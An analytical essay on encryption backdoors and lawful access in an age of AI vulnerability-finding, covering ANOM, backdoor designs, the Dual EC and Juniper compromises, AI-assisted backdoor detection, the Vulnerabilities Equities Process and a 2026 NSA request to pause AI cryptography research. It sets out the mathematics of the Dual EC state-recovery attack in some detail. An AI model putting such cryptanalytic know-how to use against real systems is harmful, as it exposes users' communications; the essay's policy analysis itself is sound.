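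Finding another copy of the data has probably been the most useful substitute. In Nebraska, police got the unencrypted Facebook messages of Jessica Burgess, who had helped her daughter get an abortion, from Meta without having to hack a phone. Prosecutors used the messages to convict both women. But companies are closing this route as well. Meta began to encrypt Messenger chats end to end by default in December 2023, and Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting encrypts iCloud backups the same way. With that setting on, Apple still holds the keys to a user's iCloud mail, contacts and calendars.

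These remaining copies are one reason to doubt that the police are going dark at all. Schneier (2026) reprinted the abstract of a new legal article, *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, in the August issue of his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. The article describes five technically distinct ways end-to-end encryption works in practice, and finds that it blocks lawful access less completely than people assume. Its authors had called the early 2010s a "golden age of surveillance" because investigators could get so much from cloud companies. The article says the description still fits, and that new government claims for restricting encryption "deserve great skepticism".

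Metadata, such as call records and a phone's location, adds to this abundance, and phone companies can sometimes supply it in real time. Cameras can now provide similar information about people without phones. The same issue of *Crypto-Gram* describes how American police used Flock cameras, which read car number plates, to search for people by description, such as "person on skateboard". In another case it describes, police tracked and arrested a writer whose car had nothing to do with the theft, because a colleague had recorded a stolen plate as "34 DTM" and left out two small digits in the middle. Such data can place a person near a crime, but proving a conspiracy often depends on what people said.

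A wiretap lets detectives hear a plan before anyone carries it out. Police usually get backups too late for this, and metadata can only hint at the plan. A hidden microphone works if the suspects talk aloud in a place the police can get into. An informant works if the group trusts him, because he can read its end-to-end encrypted messages on his own phone. Both methods take time to set up, and informants may lie or get hurt.

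Police have read encrypted messages on a large scale without hacking the phones by running the messaging service themselves. In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. A man developing a rival product, ANOM, offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. The FBI and the Australian police had a second key built into it, so that every message also sent them a copy they could read. Criminals recommended the phones to each other. By June 2021, when the police revealed the operation, they had sold more than 12,000 phones, collected 27 million messages and made over 800 arrests.

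ANOM had a backdoor, but it put only the people who bought the phones at risk, and most of them were criminals. Of the methods that don't depend on software flaws, it comes closest to replacing a wiretap. But it could not reach a suspect who used WhatsApp on an ordinary iPhone, and each operation that becomes public makes criminals more suspicious of the next service.

Criminals paid for special phones because they believed the police could get into ordinary ones. If a well-maintained iPhone became nearly impossible to hack, as Green forecasts, criminals would have less reason to buy anything else, and the police would have fewer customers for a service like ANOM. The police therefore have the fewest alternatives for getting live messages from ordinary phones, and officials could make their most persuasive case for a backdoor there.

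## What would a backdoor do to security once AI can search for it?

A government that could no longer hack phones might openly require companies to provide access, or it might secretly plant a weakness in a product. A secret weakness is useful only until someone finds it, so AI that is good at finding flaws threatens it. The safety of an openly mandated backdoor depends instead on the keys and passwords that control it and the people who hold them.

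### How the main designs work

The oldest design is key escrow. In a modern version, an app encrypts the key to each message twice, once for the recipient and once with a public key built into the app. A company or agency holds the matching private key and uses it when police bring a warrant. Anyone who steals that private key can read every message they intercept.

In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested adding the police to a chat as a silent extra participant. A messaging app gets a list of the recipients' devices from the company's server, then encrypts a copy of the message for each one. Under a court order, the company would add a police device to the list and stop the app from notifying the user. The encryption wouldn't change, but every copy of the app would need the ability to hide a participant, and a dishonest employee or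 an intruder on the server could use that ability too.

Scanning on the device happens before encryption. The phone calculates a digital fingerprint of each picture, compares it with a list of fingerprints of illegal images, and reports any match. Apple announced a system like this in 2021 and dropped it the next year, after researchers made unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. Users can't tell what is on the list, so a government that controlled it could add political images. Scanning finds only what is on the list, so it wouldn't give a detective the rest of a suspect's conversation.

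A maker can also send a suspect's phone an update that copies its messages to the police. The update would be signed to run only on that phone, like the software the FBI wanted from Apple in 2016. Apple already has the signing key, so this design needs no new secret, but staff would have to sign software for every court order, which would give forgers and bribed employees more chances. Fear of such updates might also lead people to stop installing updates, and they would then miss the patches that Green's forecast depends on.

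| Design | What an attacker would target | Could outsiders find it by examining the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Escrowed keys | The private key, or the public key in the software | Yes, but they couldn't use it without the private key |
| Silent participant | The company's server and staff | They could find the hiding feature, but probably not each use |
| Scanning on the device | The list and the reporting system | They could find the scanner, but not what the list means |
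| Update for one target | The signing process | Only by examining the target's phone |
| Secret weakness | The weakness itself | Often |

### Dual EC and Juniper

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In the early 2000s the NSA pushed for an official standard to include a random-number generator called Dual EC. Researchers had doubts about it by 2005, according to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), but the security company RSA still made it the default in a widely used encryption library.

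Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can quickly multiply a point on such a curve by a whole number to get another point, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to work backwards and find the number. The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state, and repeats two steps:

1. It multiplies Q by s and outputs 30 of the 32 bytes of the new point's x-coordinate.
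2. It multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the next state.

Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. She sees one output and tries all 65,536 possible values of the two missing bytes, which gives her the point sQ. She then multiplies it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so she can now calculate every number that follows. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this attack in 2007. Whoever chose the points in the standard could have kept d. In 2013 the New York Times, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had designed the weakness. The US standards agency, NIST, then withdrew its recommendation because nobody had described where the default points came from (*A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, 2016).

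By then someone had already taken over one copy of the weakness, in devices that Juniper Networks makes to encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper added Dual EC to its NetScreen devices in October 2008, with its own Q, and later claimed that a second generator scrambled the output before anyone could see it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues analyzed the software in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018) and found that the second generator never ran. It was inside a loop that should have stopped when a counter reached 32, but another part of the program had already set the counter to 32.

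The same release lengthened a random number that the device sends unencrypted at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes for the attack, so the old length would have prevented it. The researchers confirmed that the attack worked by putting their own Q into a NetScreen device and decrypting its connections.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q, along with the expected answer to a self-test. For about three years, Juniper's official releases let anyone who knew the new d decrypt the traffic of its customers, including the US government. Juniper announced the break-in in December 2015. Its first repair put the old Q back, and the company agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

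Juniper declined to explain publicly why it had chosen Dual EC. Press reports in 2021 said that the Pentagon had wanted Dual EC and that the intruders had links to China. Green, who helped analyse the software, thought the arrangement looked suspicious. He noted that Juniper's public certification papers listed a different generator and didn't mention Dual EC (*Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*).

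The NSA's term for a weakness that only it can use is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". The intruder didn't have to work out Juniper's d, which would have been practically impossible, because replacing Q changed which secret opened the backdoor. Key escrow is open to the same attack because it also relies on a public key stored in the software. Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding a backdoor to a clean program usually takes much larger changes than replacing a key, and engineers are more likely to notice them. An openly mandated system has one protection that Dual EC lacked, because the government could publish the correct public key and let anyone check that the product still contains it.

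### Can AI find secret weaknesses?

Green argues that planting a backdoor to spy on another government will work less well now that the target can search for it with AI. Some readers of his post went further and asked whether an AI reviewer would flag every backdoor.

AI would probably have helped find the mistake in Juniper's loop, which several experienced researchers missed even though they suspected that part of the program. In May 2026, the security researcher Taylor Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8 to find a comparable mistake in the cryptocurrency Zcash (Schneier on Security, 2026). A check that appeared to enforce a rule didn't, so an attacker could have created coins from nothing. The faulty system had been in use since 2022.

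A foreign government usually has only the compiled program, which is much harder to read than source code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could find backdoors in such programs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. In one task it found the code that ran any command a stranger sent over the network, but dismissed it as a normal feature. Models also reported problems in 28% of the clean programs, so a government that checked 1,000 clean programs would have about 280 false alarms to investigate.

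That test dates from February 2026, before Mythos, and newer models would probably do much better. But the testers made little effort to hide their backdoors, and a spy agency would try harder and could, for example, scramble the compiled code. A customer told the French security company Quarkslab that AI had made such disguises useless. Quarkslab ran its own experiments and judged the customer "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

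AI should also make it easier to examine products whose makers keep the design secret. Police and soldiers in many countries use radios built to a European standard called TETRA, whose encryption methods stayed secret for decades. In 2025, Schneier reported that three Dutch researchers had extracted an additional encryption method from one radio and found that it shrank a 128-bit key to 56 bits. That cuts the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try by a factor of nearly five billion trillion. Schneier thought the weakness looked deliberate. If it was, a backdoor exposed the police and soldiers who bought the radios for protection.

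A software maker can remove a weakness without proving that it is deliberate. In June, Schneier on Security discussed a group of easily broken encryption keys that contained long runs of zeros. Some of the keys belonged to Yahoo and Verizon. Schneier speculated that a government agency might be behind them, although the researchers who found them did not. A maker would fix the software that produced such keys either way, so ordinary AI patching can remove a secret backdoor, just as it can disable an exploit that an agency has bought.

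Testing can't find some secret weaknesses. As *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) explains, the output of a rigged generator can look perfectly random to anyone who lacks the secret. The 2016 paper on hidden discrete logarithms demonstrated a similar trick with a prime number of the kind some encryption methods rely on. The prime's hidden structure let the researchers break encryption based on it, and they knew of no practical way for an outsider to detect that structure.

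An AI reviewer could still warn that nobody had explained where a number came from. Experts gave that kind of warning about Dual EC in 2007, and Juniper added the algorithm to its products the following year. To help, AI would have to make buyers take such warnings more seriously, as well as produce more of them.

Green's claim is therefore strongest for weaknesses in software that the target can examine. It is weaker for a silent participant added on a company's server, or an update sent to a single phone, because a foreign government could search the ordinary version of the product and find no sign of either. Apple and WhatsApp now keep public records of users' encryption keys that would make a silent participant easier to detect. A government that wanted to add silent participants would have to make the companies weaken or falsify those records.

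### What if the company already knows?

An AI reviewer may well flag a mandated backdoor, but a company under a legal order already knows it is there. Its engineers would mark the warning as expected and leave the code alone. The law might also forbid them to tell anyone, as in Britain.

Outsiders could use their own models to find the backdoor and publicise it. That might embarrass the government, but it wouldn't give the outsiders access. Attackers would gain more by using AI against the systems and people around the backdoor, such as the website where police submit orders, the servers that process them and the employees who approve them. Flaws in the website and servers could be patched, but attackers with a convincing forged order wouldn't need a software flaw. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' data to hackers posing as police, according to press reports. Those hackers got basic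 account details, but a forged order for exceptional access could expose someone's private messages.

### What Salt Typhoon reached

CALEA, the 1994 law that made American carriers build wiretapping into their networks, offers the best test of mandated access over time. In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into carriers' networks. On 13 November the FBI and CISA (2024), the agency that helps protect American networks, said they had so far established that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information subject to court-ordered police requests.

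The hackers got into the wiretap systems, but they didn't always enter the networks that way. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) cites a senior FBI official who told reporters that at two victims the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA equipment. By then investigators had linked the group to intrusions at about 80 carriers in the United States and abroad. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the hackers had breached at least nine American carriers, including the wiretap systems of several.

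The privacy group EPIC (2025) went too far, given the FBI official's account, when it wrote that the hack had succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA required. The carriers would have been easy to break into even without CALEA. The hackers exploited weaknesses in Cisco routers, and many of the breached systems kept no proper record of activity. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) revealed that a government-commissioned report had warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, and that officials kept the report from the public for four years.

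But CALEA did make the break-in more valuable. Wiretap requests can show a foreign government which of its spies the FBI is watching, so that the government can warn them or cut contact. The hackers also intercepted calls and texts in some cases, according to The Record, though the FBI and CISA did not say in their announcement whether the hackers used the wiretap equipment for this.

The FBI's own systems have proved vulnerable too. In February 2026 the bureau began investigating a breach of a system that stores records of whom its targets communicate with. The intruders got in through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed the suspected link to China. After this breach, the FBI would have trouble persuading people that it could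 protect the keys to their messages.

End-to-end encrypted messages were safer from Salt Typhoon, which is why federal officials recommended them after the hack. If the encrypted apps had contained a mandated backdoor, their users would have depended on the companies and agencies holding the keys to keep the same hackers out.

The Salt Typhoon hacks partly support Green's claim that mandated access mostly harms the country that orders it. The wiretap systems held American secrets, so the breach hurt American investigations most. But the hackers also broke into carriers in many other countries, and a backdoor in a popular app would be harder to confine to one country than a backdoor in a national telephone network. If an American with a backdoored phone messages a friend in France, an intruder who gets into the American's phone can read what both of them wrote.

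### The case for exceptional access

Defenders of exceptional access argue that opponents demand a standard of perfection that no other product has to meet. In 2019, Attorney General William Barr said officials should ask whether a backdoor would make a product materially riskier than it already was. Apple protects a signing key that could compromise every iPhone, and people accept that risk in return for updates. Defenders see no reason why Apple couldn't protect one more key.

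They can also point to the harm from lawful hacking, which relies on unreported flaws and a spyware industry with a history of abuse. With mandated access, police would have to bring a court order to the company, which could keep a record and challenge orders it thought unlawful. For this reason, Levy and Robinson wanted the company to take part in each case, and they opposed giving governments unlimited access.

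Some designs would limit the damage further. Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed storing each phone's passcode on the phone itself, encrypted so that only the maker could read it. Police would need to have the phone, and opening it would permanently lock its contents against changes, so the owner could tell it had been opened. A distant thief who stole the maker's key would still need to get hold of each phone to open it. But Ozzie's design wouldn't give police the live messages that they would find hardest to get by other means.

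Green's forecast weakens Barr's argument in one way and supports it in another. Suppose intruders now have a 2% chance of getting into a given phone each year, and a backdoor would add 0.1 percentage points. That raises the risk by only one-twentieth. If AI cuts the original risk to 0.1%, the same backdoor doubles it, and Barr's comparison then favours his opponents. But the total risk would still be only 0.2%, a tenth of what it was before AI, so a defender of backdoors could fairly say that people with one would be much safer than they are today.

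Flaws usually let intruders into phones a few at a time, whereas one stolen escrow key could expose a billion people's messages at once. A 0.1% annual chance of that theft produces the same average number of victims as a million compromised phones a year, but a government can recover more easily from the hacking of a million phones than from the loss of everyone's messages. The defenders' case is therefore strongest for designs like Ozzie's, which require physical possession of the phone, and weakest for a single key that works remotely.

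### Would foreign buyers leave?

Green also thinks some foreign governments might stop using American software altogether. The United States has itself restricted equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and banned sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because it feared what their home governments could make them do, without publicly proving that either company's products contained a backdoor. An American law requiring backdoors would give other countries a much stronger reason to avoid American software.

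Judging by history, many customers would stay anyway. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 120 countries over its history. Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992 and the press reported suspicions about the machines, but the company kept some of its government customers for years. With AI, those customers could have examined the machines and found firmer evidence.

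Switching suppliers is also harder with phones than with encryption machines. France and Germany have built their own messaging apps for officials, but these run on Apple's or Google's operating systems. A secret update to the operating system could read the messages before the app encrypted them. Outside China, few governments could develop a replacement for the whole phone within several years.

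How much a backdoor weakened other countries' security would depend on whether they could stop using the affected products. If foreign governments switched to their own products, the harm would fall mainly on the country that ordered the backdoor, as Green predicts, and its spies would lose access to those governments. If they couldn't switch, that country could still use the backdoor to spy on them, and so could anyone who stole the keys.

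## Could governments keep their access by withholding flaws or restricting AI?

A government that feared losing its exploits could try to keep them working longer before it asked anyone for a backdoor. It could keep the flaws it knows about secret, or restrict the AI models that others use to find flaws. Green does not discuss the first option in his post and gives the second only a few lines.

### How the VEP weighs a flaw

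The US government already has a procedure for deciding which flaws to keep, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Few people outside government had heard of it until 2014, when reporters asked whether the NSA had known about Heartbleed. The NSA denied it, and Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published a list of questions that officials ask before they keep a flaw. In 2017 the White House released a full charter, which sets out these steps:

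1. An agency that learns of a flaw nobody has made public submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, notifies the other agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security. They have five working days to respond.
3. If they disagree, a board of their representatives discusses the flaw and can decide by majority vote.
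4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the maker within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the decision a year later.

The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against how useful the flaw is to spies or police and whether they could get the same information another way. It can also compromise, such as by limiting how agencies use the flaw.

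The charter exempts flaws that an agency has promised a supplier it will keep secret, as with the San Bernardino hack. Officials also publish very little about the results. Their first public count, for fiscal year 2023, listed 39 flaws that the government had disclosed, ten of which the board had considered in an earlier year, but did not include the number the government kept secret. Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote that the process was meant to weigh secrecy against safety but that "the scales are tilted".

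Daniel now wants to change the process he once oversaw. In September, he and Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, argued in *After the Flood* that the coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities demands changes in how the United States keeps flaws for offensive operations (Healey and Daniel, 2026). They point out that even the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to report them to the makers. The yearly review made sense when a secret flaw usually lasted for years, but it is an obvious candidate for change now that many flaws may become public before the board looks at them again.

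### What does fast rediscovery do to a secret flaw?

When an agency keeps a flaw secret, others may find it independently. Honest searchers report it, which ends the agency's access once users install the patch, while hostile searchers use it. The table shows what the agency can expect on average in the first year if both groups are equally likely to find the flaw and a patch works as soon as someone reports it. The top row uses the discovery rate from RAND's yearly figure, and the other rows multiply that rate by ten and by a hundred.

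| Yearly discovery rate for each group | Months of use for the agency | Chance that a hostile searcher finds it first | Months when both have it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.06 | 11.6 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 9.0 | 35% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.0 |

At the old rate, the agency can use the flaw for nearly a full year and shares it with an enemy for about ten days. At ten times that rate, the agency loses almost a quarter of its time with the flaw, and the shared time rises sixfold. At a hundred times the old rate, the shared time drops from that level because honest searchers soon get the flaw fixed. But the agency can use the flaw for only two months, and for half of that time an enemy can use it against the agency's own country.

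The hostile rate is a guess, since nobody knows how much rival agencies' secret collections overlap. Rates also differ greatly between flaws. A subtle flaw that no current model can find might stay in the top row, and keeping it secret could still make sense. An agency could check by running the best available models on the program. If one finds the flaw for a few dollars, other people probably will too, and the agency has little to gain by withholding it.

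Withholding flaws also does little to change how much everyone else searches for them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. If the US government had withheld the 39 flaws it disclosed in 2023, software makers' workload would hardly have changed.

A government could do more by making other people report flaws to it first. Since 2021, China has required companies to tell a ministry about flaws in their products within 48 hours. Spies who see those reports can try to exploit a flaw before users have the patch. For a program like Chrome, that gives them days or weeks. That could be enough time for an intelligence agency with an operation ready, but probably not for a detective who has just obtained a warrant.

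Officials might also have legitimate reasons to want slower patching. Hendrix and Faler point to November outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA as a sign that hurried patches are breaking things. A slower schedule would keep exploits working longer, but it would also leave banks and air traffic systems open to attack by anyone else who knew about the flaws.

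### Did the block on Mythos work?

Green writes that the US government temporarily blocked the export of Mythos, a model that was good at finding flaws, and allowed only American agencies and trusted companies to use it. He does not give the government's reasons. By August he considered the block "mostly pointless" because other laboratories, some of them Chinese, had soon caught up.

That verdict is fair if the aim was to keep foreigners from ever gaining the skill, but too harsh if the aim was to give defenders a head start, since open-weight models were still some months behind in October.

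Giving defenders a head start makes lawful hacking harder. Most of the companies that patch the world's phones and browsers are American, so they could still use a model restricted to the United States to find and fix flaws. To preserve its exploits, the government would have to stop Apple and Google from searching their own code with such models. Even then, the companies could switch to open-weight models, which would catch up with the banned ones within about half a year if the present gap held. A ban also wouldn't undo the fixes they had already made.

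The government can also restrain the laboratories less visibly. In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, officials could slow a model without a public order like the one for Mythos. The clearest example so far concerns research on encryption.

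### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

On 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptographic systems. It had been discussing these weaknesses with the companies for months. VandeHei said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

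In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

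Nobody in government has named the weak methods. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, inferred a break in elliptic-curve cryptography from a list of algorithms that the NSA told organisations to look for in their systems. The list covers most elliptic curves, including the popular 256-bit ones, but not two larger curves, P-384 and P-521. Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256, a curve used across much of the internet, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from other people. The NSA did not single out RSA, the other main public-key method, and Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, stated that the researchers had not broken its common 2,048-bit version.

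### Did the research stop?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. A Reuters report, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the NSA's request. Google's work had stopped in November, and one of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

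VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the laboratories had paused. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced limits on access but no pause. On 30 November, Anthropic also published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum methods, though it may have finished that work before any pause began. Soghoian, citing Reuters, wrote that the NSA had "already shut down" the research, but the Reuters sources said only that companies had agreed to a request.

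The same sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a "first look" at significant findings, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

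A milder precedent dates from the early 1980s, when the NSA persuaded some academic cryptographers to voluntarily send it their papers for review before publication. Public research on cryptography flourished anyway. A compulsory version might also face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

No one has produced public evidence that the NSA wants to keep the weaknesses for its own use. The agency urged the owners of classified government systems to abandon the weak methods, which seems inconsistent with trying to preserve them. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials were worried instead that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies did, and acknowledges that only people with access to classified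 information can answer.

### The objections to a pause

Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies can do the research that American ones are not allowed to do. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One source in Geo News said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has already used up most of the American lead. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

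Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, also opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts the need for careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, so less testing gives them less reason to trust it.

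Daniel Castro (2026) makes a similar case in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. He argues that limits on researchers could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. His best example is the Clipper chip of 1993, in which Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability. Under rules like those the NSA is considering, the agency might have seen such a finding first and decided who else could learn of it.

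Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagrees with these critics. He told a podcast that encryption is a special case, and that the government is right to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when". His support matters because officials can restrain research more easily when companies cooperate. But only a handful of laboratories have the unreleased models that found these weaknesses. A request that stopped their research for two months would do little to stop the thousands of companies and individuals who search software for flaws with models that anyone can use.

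### How codebreaking could reopen access

AI could also give agencies a new way to read messages, by breaking the encryption instead of hacking the phone. In September 2026, Govind Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn.

Many messaging services rely on the one-way multiplication that Dual EC also used. Two phones can agree on a secret key over an open network as follows:

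1. Both phones start from the same public point, G, on an elliptic curve.
2. The first phone chooses a secret number a and sends the point aG.
3. The second phone chooses a secret number b and sends the point bG.
4. Each phone multiplies the point it received by its own secret number. Both get abG, and they make the key from it.

An eavesdropper sees aG and bG but can't work out a or b. If AI gave her a practical way to find either one, she could calculate abG and read every message that depends on that key. She would need only a copy of the traffic, which American carriers already have to provide under a court order, and not a flaw in either phone. If the phones changed keys often, she would have to break each exchange separately, but she could still do it because each one crosses the network.

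A break could also help with seized phones, because anyone who could calculate Apple's private signing key from the public one could, without Apple's help, sign the kind of software the FBI wanted in 2016. Nobody has shown publicly that the weaknesses found in 2026 affect the keys that protect phone software, and the NSA still approves the larger curves.

The most security-conscious messaging services had prepared for such a break. Signal added a post-quantum method in 2023, and Apple added one to iMessage in 2024. Both services kept the elliptic curve as well, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods. New messages on these services should stay private even if someone breaks the elliptic curve. Older messages and services that were slower to upgrade are more exposed, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

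Intelligence agencies would therefore gain the most, since they have the mathematicians and computers and can store foreign traffic for years. They might not share a method with police because they fear it would come out in court. Foreign agencies could use the same mathematics against Americans. The access would also shrink as services moved to the new standards. Google and Mozilla have sped up their plans because of the December announcements.

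### Why Schneier doubts a practical collapse

Bruce Schneier is less worried than most about sudden collapse. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), published two days before the NSA's announcement, he distinguished a result that astonishes cryptographers from one that lets somebody read real traffic.

Arithmetic shows how wide the gap between the two can be. The best publicly known attack on a well-chosen 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. Suppose, generously, that an agency has a computer that can do a billion billion of these steps per second.

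| Steps needed to find one key | Time needed |
|---:|---:|
| 2^128 | 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | Two weeks |

An attack that took 2^100 steps would be more than 200 million times faster than the best one known. Cryptographers would call the curve broken and stop recommending it, but no police force could use the attack to read messages. If an attack took 2^80 steps, the agency could recover about 26 keys a year, enough for a few important targets but not for mass surveillance.

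Two earlier results from Mythos also fell well short of a practical break. One, as Green described it, was an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, that roughly halved its security in bits. Designers could restore the margin by doubling the key size. The other was an attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard symmetric cipher, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the ten or more in real use. The attacker first had to get 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under the secret key, and the attack then needed 2^89 operations.

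Schneier thinks symmetric ciphers like AES are mostly deliberate "muddle", which makes them harder for a brilliant mathematician to break than public-key methods. Public-key methods need a neat mathematical structure to work, and AI may find a shortcut through it. Phones encrypt messages with a symmetric cipher but agree on its key by a public-key method, so an eavesdropper who breaks that method can get the key and read the messages without attacking the cipher.

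RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and Schneier also quotes Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, on why factoring may not suddenly become easy. Marlinspike thinks that AI makes progress in mathematics partly by finding connections between fields when few people know both. Factoring is simple to state, and people have looked for shortcuts for centuries, so they have probably missed fewer connections there. His argument is weaker for elliptic curves, which Schneier says people have studied less thoroughly than RSA but more thoroughly than the lattice methods.

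By the same reasoning, the lattice methods should be the easiest for AI to break because they are the newest. Schneier was therefore surprised that the NSA advised moving to them, until he saw signs of a problem with elliptic curves. Outside cryptographers have judged that Anthropic's November work on lattices does not threaten systems in use. Services that combine a lattice method with an older one would also stay secure unless both failed. After the announcement, Schneier still thought panic was unwarranted, though he called the matter "real and important".

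If every public-key method failed, Schneier would fall back on symmetric cryptography alone. Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, worked this way, and so do mobile phone networks. Two phones that had never been in contact would then need a trusted server to give them a shared key. That server could also give the key to the police, who could read messages again without exploiting a flaw or breaking a cipher. Schneier suggests splitting the key among five servers so that none holds all of it, but a government with authority over all five could order each to hand over its part.
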